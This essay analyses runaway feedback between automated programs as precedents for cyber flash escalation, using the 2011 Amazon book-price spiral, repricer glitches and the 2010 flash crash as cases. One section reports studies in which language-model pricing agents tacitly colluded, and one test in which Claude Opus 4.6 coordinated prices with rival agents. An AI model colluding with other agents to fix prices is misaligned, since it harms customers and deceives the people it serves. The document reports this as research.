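# Runaway interactions between automated programs as precedents for cyber flash escalation

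## Runaway interactions and the idea of flash escalation

Flash escalation is a rise in the severity of a conflict, driven by automated responses, that is too fast for people to stop in time. Writers on war and cyber conflict have drawn the idea mostly from accidents elsewhere, in which automated programs reacted to one another in ways their owners never intended. In 2011, two booksellers' pricing programs raised the price of a textbook on fly genetics to $23.7 million. Trading programs deepened the fall in US share prices on 6 May 2010. Welchia, a worm (a program that copies itself from computer to computer without a user's help), flooded networks while removing another worm, Blaster. Rival malicious programs have also competed for control of the same household devices. These writers worry that the automated cyber defences of two states could similarly set each other off, escalating from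 a network intrusion to a war.

### How a loop runs away

A response rule specifies what a program does when it detects a given event. For example, a thermostat switches on the heating when the room falls below 19 degrees. A bad response rule may do only limited damage by itself. A runaway also needs a closed loop, in which each program's output becomes the other's input.

A microphone near its own loudspeaker shows the same arrangement without any programs. When somebody coughs, the amplifier strengthens the sound, the loudspeaker plays it, and part of it returns to the microphone and is amplified again. If the amplifier makes the sound 50 times stronger and one hundredth of it returns, each trip halves the cough, and it dies away. If the microphone is closer and one fortieth returns, each trip multiplies the sound by 1.25. The cough then grows into a howl, and is more than nine times as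 strong after ten trips.

The multiplier for one full trip is the loop gain. A disturbance grows if the gain is above one and dies out if it is below one. If one program answers with *a* times what it receives and the other with *b* times, the loop gain is the product of these reaction factors, *g* = *a* × *b*, and a disturbance of size *d* becomes *d* × *g*ⁿ after *n* trips. If both answer with 1.1 times what they receive, the gain is 1.21 and the disturbance grows nearly sevenfold in ten trips. If one answers with 1.3 times what it receives and the other with 0.7 times, the gain is 0.91 and the exchange fades. Neither owner can work out the gain from its own program alone, because the other factor is in the other side's code.

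The gain *g* decides whether a disturbance grows, but the speed of growth also depends on the time *T* that one trip around the loop takes. Growing by a factor *K* takes *T* × ln *K* / ln *g*. Sound crosses a metre in about three thousandths of a second, so a howl with a gain of 1.25 gets ten times stronger in roughly three hundredths of a second, too fast for a person to react. The booksellers' programs had almost the same gain, but their prices rose slowly enough for a person to step in. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, puts the rise at about 27 percent a day, so each tenfold increase took between nine and ten days.

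Damping is anything that lowers loop gain. Heavy curtains do this in a concert hall, and buyers attracted by low prices do it in a market. In a conflict, a rule to answer each blow with a smaller one would do it. A brake stops or limits an interaction from outside the programs' own rules. Examples include a sound engineer turning down the volume, a cap, a human approval, and a trading pause (the automatic halt that an exchange imposes when prices move too far too fast, which traders often call a circuit breaker). Damping works on every trip around the loop, whether or not anyone has noticed a problem, while a brake works only if something outside the loop can detect the trouble and has the power to act on it.

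Real loops differ from this arithmetic in two ways. First, every runaway eventually reaches a limit, just as a howl levels off at the amplifier's maximum power, so the danger depends on how much harm it can do by then. Second, the gain can change. If a rule does little below a threshold and a great deal above it, the loop can stay quiet for months before its gain rises above one in a single pass.

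### Three patterns that look alike

Stories about programs "fighting" lump together three arrangements that behave quite differently.

In a one-way reaction, one program acts on another that does not respond. *Army of None* describes an example from law enforcement. When the FBI took down Coreflood, a botnet (a set of infected devices under one operator's control), it redirected the infected computers to friendly servers, which automatically sent back a command to stop. One-way reactions can still do great harm if the program acts too often or in too many places at once, but the harm comes from that program's own activity and not from an exchange between programs.

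In a contest over a shared resource, each program is built to hold the same device, or the same slice of memory, and to shut others out. Neither has to detect what the other is doing, only whether the resource is free. The contest ends when one program holds the resource securely, or it restarts each time the resource becomes free. The amount of the resource limits how much the programs can compete for.

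A closed loop is the only pattern in which each program's output changes what the other does next and the effect returns to the first program, so only a closed loop has a loop gain. A contest can become a closed loop if each side responds to a loss by trying harder. The loop is closed if, had one program acted more weakly, the other would have done so too, and the first would have reacted to that. The cases in the following sections fall under different patterns, and the pattern of each case limits how much we can learn from it about two states' defences.

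### From flash crash to flash war

Caton (2013) raised the cyber version of this worry in *Complexity and Emergence in Ultra-Tactical Cyberspace Operations*. Caton called operations "ultra-tactical" if they are over before a person can think about them, and set the threshold at about 650 milliseconds, the time a chess grandmaster needs to see danger in an opponent's move. The paper was about emergence, which is behaviour of a whole system that nobody designed into its parts. Caton took the term "Dragon-King" from Didier Sornette, who studies extreme events, for a catastrophe that can come from the strong coupling of very similar parts and needs no large push to start it. Caton's main example was the 2010 crash, in which trading programs that were each well designed interacted to produce a collapse. Caton argued that standardised desktops, centralised networks and automated responses could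 move military networks towards the same condition.

The enemy plays a small part in this. Caton sketched several possible futures and thought Dragon-Kings were likely in the one labelled "Self Inflicted", where only the military automates its defences, on networks cut off from the internet. Any trouble there has to start inside the military's own systems. Caton describes the loop between states in the other paper from that year, on the limits of automated cyber attack, in NATO CCD COE's *5th International Conference on Cyber Conflict* (2013). In that paper, the automated response is a counter-strike against an attacker. It may spill over into a third country, which may answer in kind, and a cycle of escalation may follow with little deliberate decision by anyone.

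Caton's evidence came from near-misses in which people made the decisions. In January 1995 the Russian military thought a Norwegian research rocket might be the start of a nuclear attack, and Russia's leaders waited almost seven minutes until it was clear that the rocket was heading elsewhere. Caton asked how such episodes would have gone with automated responses, which is a fair question but a thought experiment rather than evidence of how automated systems have behaved.

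*When 'Killer Robots' Declare War* (Velez-Green, 2015) uses the phrase "flash war". Defense One published the essay in April 2015, in the week of a United Nations debate on autonomous weapons. Velez-Green was then a research intern at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The essay groups three episodes: the book price, the 2010 crash, and the night in September 1983 when a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false. In the first two, programs reacted to one another. The Soviet alarm was a malfunction that a person caught, so it is a reason to keep people in the decision but not evidence about feedback loops between programs.

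Scharre, who directed a CNAS initiative on future warfare, took up the comparison the next year. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons Fears and the Davos World Economic Forum*, mentioned the "flash war" in a single line, calling it disastrous. Scharre (2016) gave a fuller argument a month later in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*. There, Scharre argued that the damage a failing system can do depends on the hazard of its task and the time that passes before a person can correct it. Competition adds to the risk, in Scharre's view, because rivals are unlikely to share their algorithms, which makes a surprise between them more likely, and because an enemy can bait a program whose behaviour it can predict.

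Scharre also noted that stock markets have regulators who can impose a halt, whereas in war "there is no arbiter to call 'time out'". A shorter article in Foreign Policy (2018) repeated the point. In *Army of None* he applied the idea to networks, writing that automated hacking back, in which a program decides by itself to counterattack an intruder, could cause a "flash cyberwar". He called this a theoretical concept with no publicly known examples, but added that it is hard to be sure that something has not happened in cyberspace.

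By then the term was spreading and being used more broadly. Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), three American officers, opened an article with an imagined "flash war" in May 2024, a limited nuclear exchange between the United States and China. In their story, national leaders give the order, and neither side has deployed fully autonomous weapons. Research had lagged behind the term's use, and Altmann and Sauer (2017) observed in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* that the effect of autonomous weapons on peace and stability had received comparatively little systematic attention.

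Kyle Brown, Julian Gould and Jesse Hamilton later included human behavior in the argument in *Preventing a flash war*, published by the University of Pennsylvania's Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law after the second Trump administration issued an executive order on AI. They write that human investors also sold during the 2010 crash and made it worse. A commander with minutes to decide may likewise defer to the machine's advice, so human oversight might only delay escalation. They also reason that if a crash can happen in a tightly regulated market, a war could erupt even faster on a battlefield. But markets differ from battlefields in more than regulation, because trading programs meet on shared exchanges and react to the same prices, while two militaries' systems may have no such common signal.

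### The 2015 scenario

Velez-Green went further than a comparison and described how two cyber defences would do it. The Defense One scenario runs as follows.

1. Country A breaks into Country B's networks to steal information.
2. B's defences trace the intrusion and attack A's cyber infrastructure, without asking anyone.
3. A's defences reply in kind, which closes the loop. (The printed text has "Country B" here, evidently a slip.)
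4. The volume of attacks rises until it trips preset red lines, and the systems extend their retaliation to new networks. The same widening could happen without red lines, as attacks take old networks down and new ones come online to retaliate.

Severity rises at the second step, before there is any loop, because B answers a theft with an attack. The third step adds less than it seems to, because a reply in kind has a reaction factor of about one. If both sides keep replying in kind, the exchange continues without growing. Growth requires replies that overshoot, new attacks that start faster than old ones end, or red lines, which are thresholds that can suddenly raise a loop's gain. The scenario therefore depends heavily on how someone wrote the rules for widening the conflict.

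Velez-Green argued that people might notice an escalation early and still not stop it, because they would be in a prisoner's dilemma: each side does better by carrying on, whatever the other does, although both would prefer that both stopped. If B's operators switch off their counterattacks first, A can exploit them unless the two sides trust each other or have some means of enforcing a halt.

The strength of this trap depends on what the counterattacks achieve. If they disable the machines that A is attacking from, stopping the counterattacks leaves B more exposed. If they mostly punish A, B could stop them and keep blocking intrusions at its own border without becoming much less safe. The Defense One essay described hacking back as feasible but extremely challenging, and as neither current nor anticipated American policy.

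### What a precedent would have to show

Historical analogies are common in writing on cyber conflict, and the Carnegie Endowment (2017) introduced a volume of them by remarking that analogies both "inform and misinform". A precedent for the 2015 scenario would have to match it at the points where the scenario could fail.

Flash escalation would need a closed loop between programs whose owners did not control each other's rules. The gain would have to stay above one for several trips around the loop without a person pushing it up, which may not happen in a conflict. An essay on The Forge, an Australian defence website, argues that automated systems make escalation more likely, but it also reports a contrary finding by the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg. In his wargames and surveys, the loss of a drone tended to draw milder retaliation than the loss of a crewed aircraft. The participants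 were people choosing how to respond, and their restraint was a form of damping that a program has only if somebody writes it in.

A runaway interaction is a precedent for flash escalation only if people were watching, wanted to stop it and had the means, but were still too late. A runaway that lasted for days because nobody was looking is evidence of inattention. To be a precedent for the prisoner's dilemma, the case must also involve somebody who could have stopped but continued because stopping would have hurt them.

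Anyone can see a price rise because it is a single number, but escalation may not be a matter of quantity. The Forge essay draws on the strategist Richard Smoke, who defined escalation as crossing a limit that both sides recognise, whatever the size of the act. By that definition, disabling one hospital might be escalation even if a thousandfold increase in hostile traffic was not. A case of runaway growth in some quantity therefore supports the mechanism, but applying the case to escalation still requires a link between that quantity and a limit that states care about.

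The scenario also assumes that B's counterattack hits A. Attackers often work through other people's computers, and *Army of None* warns that hacking back can therefore draw in third parties. A misdirected counterattack may never reach A's defences, in which case no feedback loop forms between A and B, or it may hit a third state and start the cycle that Caton described.

Finally, how the precedent ended matters. If the runaway interaction died out by itself, something damped it, and the same may not be true of two hostile defences. If an exchange or a regulator halted it, the case shows that a brake can work where someone has authority over both sides. Scharre notes that states have no such arbiter, so each would have to find a brake that it could apply alone or persuade its opponent to share.

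## Two pricing programs and a $23.7 million book

The book price is the easiest of these cases to check, because each program simply multiplied the other's price by a fixed number, and an outsider worked out both numbers. In the spring of 2011, a postdoc in the laboratory of Michael Eisen, an evolutionary biologist at the University of California, Berkeley, went to Amazon for an extra copy of Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*, a 1992 book that was out of print. Eisen reported in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* that Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91. The other new copy cost $2,198,177.95, according to *Internet Meme of the Day* (2011), a post about the find on the blog Nanopolitan.

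Eisen first suspected a joke, but both sellers had thousands of customer ratings, and when he reloaded the page the next day, both prices had risen to nearly $2.8 million. He kept watching and found a pattern. Once a day, one seller, profnath, set its price to 0.9983 times that of the other, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one.

Eisen could only guess at the sellers' reasons. Profnath presumably had a copy and wanted to be the cheapest, by about 17 cents on a $100 book. Bordeebook's rule is odder because it ensured that a cheaper new copy was always on sale. Eisen's preferred explanation is that bordeebook did not have the book. It had far more good ratings than most sellers, so a cautious buyer might pay extra to order from it. Bordeebook would then buy profnath's copy and send it on, using the 27 percent mark-up to cover its costs.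 Gregory (2011), in *The Genetics of Book Price Design*, suggests another motive from inside the book trade: some sellers overprice to imply that their copy or service is better. Either rule works tolerably when a person sets the rival's price.

### Ten rounds

One full round multiplies the price by both factors, so the loop gain is

*g* = 0.9983 × 1.270589 = 1.2684

After *n* rounds, bordeebook's price is $2,198,177.95 × *g*ⁿ, and it doubles about every 2.9 rounds (ln 2 / ln *g*). After two rounds it is $3,536,675, within a dollar of the price Eisen saw at the end of the second day. After ten rounds it is 10.78 times the starting price, which matches the peak of $23,698,655.93 that the listing reached on 18 April. The fit is too close for anyone to have adjusted either price along the way.

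The climb had probably begun long before the postdoc looked for the book. If the price started at $134.97, which bordeebook charged after the episode, the same rules would take about 41 rounds to raise it to $2.2 million. At one round a day, that is almost six weeks in which neither owner stepped in. Reaching the peak would take 51 rounds, or less than a minute at one round a second. The episode is therefore an example of a loop with a gain above one, but not of people trying to stop such a loop and being too slow.

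Neither rule took sales into account, so losing customers could not slow the price increases. The used copies at $35.54 made no difference either, so profnath's program presumably compared only new copies. Only two new copies were on sale, so each program reacted only to the other's price. A third new copy at a fixed $50 might have stopped both prices from rising. If profnath's rule was to undercut the cheapest rival, its price would have stayed at $49.92 and bordeebook's at $63.42.

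Whether prices rose or fell depended on bordeebook's mark-up. Since profnath set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's, the gain is below one for any mark-up factor smaller than 1/0.9983, or about 1.0017. If bordeebook had added 0.1 percent instead of 27 percent, both prices would have fallen, halving in a little under a thousand rounds. If it had undercut profnath by the same percentage that profnath undercut it, they would have halved in about 204 rounds. Gregory describes downward races as the usual outcome for used books. They often end at a penny, with the seller making its profit on shipping.

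On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97, again 1.270589 times as much. One correction therefore fixed both listings. Accounts differ on who made it. Anderson (2011), in *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon*, credits profnath, while the news agency UPI reported Eisen's view that an Amazon employee had probably spotted the prices. If profnath made the correction, one owner ended the runaway without the other's consent, whereas Amazon would have acted with authority over both sellers.

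Lowering the price did not reduce the factor by which the programs multiplied it each round. On 23 April, Anderson found the price back up at $237.19. The old factors would have produced $217 after two rounds and $275 after three, so somebody may have changed a rule by then. When Adweek looked, profnath no longer had the book and bordeebook was asking $976.98. No account mentions a sale anywhere near the peak, so the false price seems to have cost nobody anything.

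According to INSEAD Knowledge's *How pricing automation impacting e-commerce*, neither program had price bounds. A bound would have stopped the climb but also made the loop much harder to see. In a discussion under Crooked Timber's *Some restrictions apply* (2011), a reader pointed to used books on offer at $999.98 and $999.99, and guessed that one seller's program had raised its price to its cap and another was pricing a cent below. If that guess is right, such caps would explain why so few spirals become famous.

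### A fall to a penny

Sellers did lose money when another pricing program set prices too low. RepricerExpress, a tool from a company in Derry, Northern Ireland, adjusted sellers' prices on Amazon to keep them competitive. *Online sellers badly hit after Amazon 1p glitch* (Channel 4 News, 2014) reported that it cut the prices of some goods on Amazon's British site to as little as 1p between 7 and 8 pm on 12 December 2014. One video games retailer had already shipped £10,990.78 worth of stock. *Nightmare before Christmas for Amazon sellers* (London Loves Business, 2014) reported that the owner of a fancy dress company said she had lost about £20,000 overnight.

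According to Bold (2014), RepricerExpress said that Amazon had cancelled the vast majority of the orders and that restoring the prices had taken a few more hours. But Amazon could cancel only orders that sellers had not yet dispatched, as the marketing agency Tinuiti noted. A video game priced at a penny attracts many buyers, unlike a book priced at $23.7 million, which attracts none. The buyers' orders would have damped the fall if they had pushed the price back up, but they only depleted sellers' stock, and some sellers lost all of theirs within the hour.

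It is unclear whether the RepricerExpress incident was a loop. Fortune's *Businesses livid as software glitch causes their stock to sell* (2014) described a self-reinforcing loop, and INSEAD Knowledge blamed a rule that priced each item slightly below its competitors, but Tinuiti noted that RepricerExpress had given no official cause. Two programs that each undercut the other by 1 percent would need 344 rounds to take a price from £10 to 1p, or about one round every ten seconds for the whole hour. Software can do that, but a single fault that set every item to its minimum price would need only one step. The incident is therefore weak evidence of a runaway, though it is good evidence of how quickly other people can turn a wrong output into a loss.

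Amazon had anticipated the risk. A similar fault had reportedly hit 100 merchants in 2012, according to EcommerceBytes, a trade news site. The week before the 2014 failure, Amazon's British arm had told sellers they would have to set minimum and maximum prices from 14 January 2015.

### Programs that learn their prices

The booksellers' rules stayed the same however absurd the results became. Economists have since studied programs that revise their own rules according to the profit they bring in. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, used Q-learning, a method in which a program keeps a table of estimated values, one for each price it could set in each situation. After every round it corrects one entry:

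*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← (1 − α) *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α [π + δ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)]

Here *s* is the situation, *a* the price the program chose and π the profit it earned. The last term is the highest value in the table for the next situation, *s*′, discounted by δ because it lies in the future. The learning rate α sets how far one round can shift the estimate. The program occasionally picks a price at random to test prices it would otherwise never try. Because *s* consists of recent prices, including the rival's, two such programs form a closed loop in which each responds to the other's prices.

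Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each experiment in a simulated market. They compared the results with the competitive price, at which neither seller could earn more in a single round by changing its own price, and the monopoly price, which one owner of both firms would charge. The programs usually settled a little below the monopoly price and well above the competitive one, although nobody had told them to cooperate and they could not communicate. When one cut its price, the other cut too, and then both gradually returned to the old level, so the loop gain around the high price is below one.

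Learning this took hundreds of thousands of rounds, though prices began to rise much earlier. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), programs using a newer learning method reached collusive prices far faster, but only in some runs. It is also unclear how much the collusion depends on the punishment. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, set out to test this by measuring the programs' responses separately from the phase in which they learn. In the simulations of *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026), collusion was more likely when a program could detect and react to its rival's current update, and random noise in the update times could reduce collusion.

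Evidence from real markets gives some support. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) studied German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They inferred which stations had bought it from sudden changes in how each station set prices. They used adoption decisions at brand headquarters to separate the software's effect from a station's reasons for buying it. A working paper under Assad's name put the rise in margins at 9 percent for stations with competitors. In markets with two stations, margins did not change if only one adopted the software, but rose by 28 percent if both did. Harrington (2024) quotes a later version that extends the pattern to markets with three stations. The data cover margins and not the programs' rules, so we cannot tell from them whether the software had learned to punish price cuts. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) reports that Musolff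 also found repricing patterns on Amazon consistent with tacit collusion (high prices without any agreement).

Language models need no such training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of GPT-4 price rival products for 300 rounds, with plain instructions to maximise long-run profit. Each copy could read the last 100 rounds of prices and its own notes. Across 21 runs with each of two prompts, prices ended above the competitive level, and a few words in the prompt determined how far above. Planting a note about avoiding price wars made a model charge more. When they repeated the test with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, the average price was 1.79, against a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92.

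Fish and colleagues also measured how strongly the GPT-4 agents reacted to each other's prices. A one-dollar change in the rival's last price was associated with a 10-cent change in an agent's price under one prompt and a 2-cent change under the other. The same change in the agent's own last price was associated with larger changes of 48 and 28 cents. If both agents follow these averages and both prices jump by a dollar, 59 cents of the jump remains after one round under the first prompt and 30 cents under the second. Bordeebook's program, by comparison, set its price at 1.27 times its rival's. However, the estimates describe small movements around each run's usual level and do not test the effect of a large shock. The prompt also gave a maximum price that any customer would pay, but the agents settled far below it, so it probably wasn't what kept their prices from rising.

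The high prices break down fairly easily. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on DeepSeek-R1, an open model, and varied one difference between the sellers at a time. A "patient" agent was instructed to maximise long-term profit, and a "myopic" one short-term profit.

| Sellers in the market | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
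| One patient, one myopic | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| One larger model, one smaller, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most kinds of difference weakened the effect, but a gap in model size did not. The larger model led and the smaller one followed.

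*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studies a harsher market, in which the cheaper seller takes every customer. Seven standard learning programs played each other for ten million rounds. Of the 21 pairings without a program called UCB, 20 ended near the competitive price. Two copies of UCB playing each other stayed close to the highest price the market allowed. Language models kept prices high if they saw the rival's raw price history and set a price every round, but moved towards competitive prices if they saw only summaries and revised their pricing at intervals. Some mixed pairs never settled. One agent kept returning to a high price, the other priced just below it, and the first occasionally cut its own price to win back some sales.

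Models that can talk to each other may simply agree on prices. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes a February 2026 test by Andon Labs, a company that has AI models run simulated vending businesses. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common price levels to rival agents and later noted that "my pricing coordination worked".

### Do interacting programs tend to run away?

Programs like the booksellers' respond only to each other's prices, so unless the gain of the feedback loop is exactly one, the price drifts until it reaches a cap or a floor, or until a person intervenes.

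Learning programs also take profit as an input, and profit falls once the price passes the monopoly level. This feedback can stop them from raising the price further, and neither bookseller's program had it. The usual unintended result is a stable price that is too high, which can last much longer than a spiral because no single price looks absurd. UCB shows that learning does not guarantee a sensible final price. Most of these results come from simulated markets where the programs had many rounds to adjust.

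Automated pricing is also far more common than known spirals. Calvano and colleagues cite a 2015 sample of over 1,600 best-selling items on Amazon in which more than a third of the sellers had already automated their prices. Eisen thought it impossible that his lab had found the only upward spiral, and he was probably right, since reporters don't cover a book whose price gets stuck at $999.99. Even so, the pricing evidence supports only the narrow claim that programs can run away when they respond to each other but not to anything that gets worse as the numbers grow.

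## The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 5 or 6 percent in about four and a half minutes and regained most of the loss over the next fifteen. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, dropped by roughly 1,000 points. No news that afternoon could explain such a sharp fall and quick recovery. Regulators placed a selling program at the centre of the crash, in which people lost real money. Like the booksellers' programs, it reacted to a number that other programs could drive up, in this case the volume of trading.

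The crash began in the market for futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something on a later date at a price agreed now. The E-mini is a future on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. It settles in cash at $50 per index point, so one contract was worth about $55,000 that day, and it trades only on the electronic platform of CME Group, a Chicago exchange company. Liquidity is how easily people can buy or sell without moving the price. Market makers supply it by offering both to buy and to sell throughout the day, and earn the small difference between the two prices. High-frequency traders are firms whose programs trade thousands of times a day and hold very little at any moment. Many work much like market makers, but nobody in the E-mini has a duty to keep making offers.

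Buy-side depth is the number of contracts that people are waiting to buy in the exchange's order book, and it shows how much selling the market can absorb. Berman (2010), an adviser at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading, described how it shrank that day in *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*. It started the day at about 100,000 contracts and had fallen below 50,000 by mid-afternoon. Investors were nervous about Greece's debts, and there had been violence in Athens the day before. Close to the current price, however, depth stayed steady and the gap between buying and selling prices stayed narrow, so a trader who watched only the best prices would have seen little wrong.

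### Thirteen minutes

At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, an American mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as protection against a fall in the shares it owned. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, name the company as Waddell & Reed. According to a joint report by the staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the program was designed to sell 9 percent of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, quote this passage of the report but wrongly mark 2:32 as Central time, which is an hour behind Eastern.

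Waddell & Reed had made a sale of similar size within the previous year. It then combined trading by hand with programs that used price and time as well as volume, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. On 6 May the whole sale took about twenty minutes.

At first there were enough buyers among high-frequency traders, investors who wanted to keep the contracts, and arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets. The arbitrageurs bought E-minis and simultaneously sold either the underlying shares or SPY, a fund that tracks the same index, and this carried the selling pressure into the stock market.

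Between 2:41 and 2:44 the high-frequency traders cut their holdings by about 2,000 contracts while trading nearly 140,000, according to a passage of the official report quoted in the blog post *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010). Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011) called this rapid buying and selling among the fast traders a "hot potato" effect in *The Flash Crash*, an earlier version of the Kirilenko study.

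Meanwhile, buy-side depth had fallen to 15,000 contracts by 2:40 and to below 1,050 by 2:45:28. By then the selling program had averaged about 2,600 contracts a minute. At that rate, the program would have taken 38 minutes to fill the morning's buy orders, but only 24 seconds to fill those left at 2:45:28.

In the thirteen and a half minutes after the program started, the E-mini fell from 1,127.75 to 1,070. It then slipped to 1,062, and within the next second a cascade of orders took it to 1,056, 6.4 percent below its starting price. Most of the fall came in the last three and a half minutes. The next trade would have been 6.5 points lower, but CME Group's platform allowed a jump of no more than 6 points, so it stopped trading at 2:45:28.

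This trading pause lasted five seconds. Traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trade could go through until the platform matched the waiting orders in an auction, as it does at the start of each trading day. Trading resumed at 1,056.75, and the price wavered for another five seconds before it began to climb. At 3:06 it was 1,123.75, almost back to its 2:32 level.

### The loop through trading volume

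Waddell & Reed's program and fast traders formed a closed loop through trading volume. The program sold contracts to the traders, who resold them to one another, and every resale added to the volume. A minute later, the higher volume caused the program to sell more. *High Frequency Trading and the Flash Crash*, a set of slides by Kirilenko's co-author Kyle, describes this loop and adds that the faster selling probably made the temporary fall in price larger.

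CME Group later described the rule as a way of adapting to the market's liquidity, since a seller who takes a fixed share of the volume sells less when the market is quiet. But this works only if high volume means many people want to buy. On 6 May, much of the volume came from traders trying to sell contracts they had just bought.

A rough model shows how strong the loop would have to be to run away. Suppose that each contract the program sold led to *m* trades within a minute, counting the program's own sale and every resale. The program sold 0.09 contracts for each contract traded in the previous minute, so the loop gain is

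*g* = 0.09 × *m*

The gain, *g*, exceeds one only if each contract changes hands more than 11 times. Below that, volume rises but levels off. If other people's trading adds a steady *B* contracts a minute, total volume settles at *B* / (1 − *g*) contracts a minute, so a gain of 0.5 doubles the volume and a gain of 0.9 multiplies it by ten.

CME Group's *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010) gives the actual volumes, in Central time. In Eastern time they are:

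| Period | E-mini contracts traded |
|---|---|
| 2:30–2:35 | 73,880 |
| 2:35–2:40 | 161,723 |
| 2:40–2:45 | 247,653 |
| 2:45–2:50 | 276,094 |
| 2:50–2:55 | 205,188 |
| 2:55–3:00 | 112,800 |

Volume in the busiest five minutes was 3.7 times that in the first five. A gain of about 0.73 could have produced that increase without any runaway, if each contract changed hands about eight times. The true gain was probably lower, because falling prices also brought in people whose trading was unrelated to the program. Growth also slowed from one period to the next, as it would in a loop that is levelling off. A short burst with a gain above one might not show up in five-minute totals, but the totals suggest that the loop amplified the selling and did not run away by itself.

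The price fell so far because of a second feedback loop. When a price drops, some traders sell, many through stop orders (standing instructions to sell if the price reaches a certain level) and others because they expect the fall to continue. Their selling lowers the price again. Normally the low price also attracts buyers, which damps the loop and keeps its gain below one. As the buy orders ran out, a sale of the same size moved the price further and set off more selling, so the loop's gain rose even though every program's rule stayed the same. Waddell & Reed's program did nothing to slow the fall because its rule did not take price into account.

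### From futures to single shares

The stock market had its own liquidity crisis after the one in the E-mini. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 levels. Most of the damage came after the futures had turned upwards. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture traded at $39.98 at 2:46, fell to one cent within about three minutes, and were back at $39.51 by 2:50. Apple briefly traded at almost $100,000 a share.

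Prices as extreme as one cent a share can occur without a feedback loop. A one-cent trade happens when an order to sell at any price arrives and the only remaining order to buy is at a cent. Some firms kept such buy orders, called stub quotes, in the order book without expecting anyone to trade with them. When the serious buyers left, the stub quotes were the next orders to be filled.

SEC staff spent that summer interviewing the firms that had left the market, holding up to four interviews a day. The firms said that prices were moving too fast, that they had reached their own limits on risk, holdings or losses, and that they could not tell whether the prices on their screens were real. They could not trade safely on wrong data, and they were not sure they wanted to trade even if the data were right. The staff had expected to hear about technical conflicts between exchanges. Berman was struck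 by Procter & Gamble, a maker of household goods, whose shares were down 23 percent at one point. He estimated that $25 million of buying would have absorbed the selling at that price, but no buyers stepped in, and a minute later the shares were down 36 percent.

Each firm's safeguards stopped its own programs and protected the firm as intended. But the firms that stopped were the ones supplying liquidity, so each stop left the market less able to dampen price swings. They also stopped at different moments. Berman compared the result to a stadium in which half the spectators stand up and the other half can no longer see. The firms' position resembles the prisoner's dilemma in Velez-Green's scenario because each firm was safer out of the market whatever the others did, but all of them would have lost less if everyone had stayed.

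The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in shares whose prices moved too far, including Procter & Gamble at 2:45:52 and Accenture at 2:46:10. Orders went to other exchanges, where there were fewer buyers, and the two shares reached their lowest prices 83 and 104 seconds later, respectively. CME Group thought these differences between exchanges' rules might explain the whole incident, though as a futures exchange it had an interest in placing the cause in the stock market. But the firms in Berman's interviews said they had taken the slowdowns as a sign of a volatile market and had still been able to send their orders elsewhere. Ananth Madhavan's *Exchange-Traded Funds, Market Structure, and the Flash Crash* (2012) gives CME Group's view some support, because measures of how widely trading was spread across venues helped to explain the extreme price moves.

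### How the fast traders behaved

Kirilenko and colleagues had a record of who did what, which most researchers studying runaway programs lack. Their data covered every regular E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, with the account on each side, the time to the second and which side initiated the trade. More than 15,000 accounts traded over the four days.

Kirilenko and colleagues used only the three days before the crash to identify intermediaries, who buy and sell all day without building up a position. To qualify, an account had to trade at least ten contracts on one of those days, end the day with a net position that averaged no more than 5 percent of its daily volume, and keep its holdings from minute to minute within about half a percent of that volume. They called the 16 most active of these accounts High Frequency Traders and the rest, about 190 on an average day, Market Makers. Because the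 labels were based on earlier days, an account kept its label even if it behaved differently in the crash.

They then measured how each group's holdings moved with the price, second by second:

Δ*y*ₜ = α + φ Δ*y*ₜ₋₁ + δ *y*ₜ₋₁ + Σ βᵢ Δ*p*ₜ₋ᵢ + εₜ

*y* is the number of contracts the group holds, and Δ*p* is the change in price in each second, from the current one (*i* = 0) back to twenty seconds earlier. The β coefficients describe how the group trades as prices move. The coefficient δ measures how strongly the group returns to its usual holdings, α is a constant, and ε is what the equation leaves unexplained. If the fast traders changed their behaviour in the crash, the coefficients for those minutes should differ from the usual ones.

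The High Frequency Traders' trading pattern hardly changed. During the fall, only the coefficient for the price change four seconds earlier changed detectably. Several coefficients changed during the recovery, but a joint test still gave little evidence of a new pattern. The Market Makers' pattern did change, and the joint test for them was significant at the 1 percent level.

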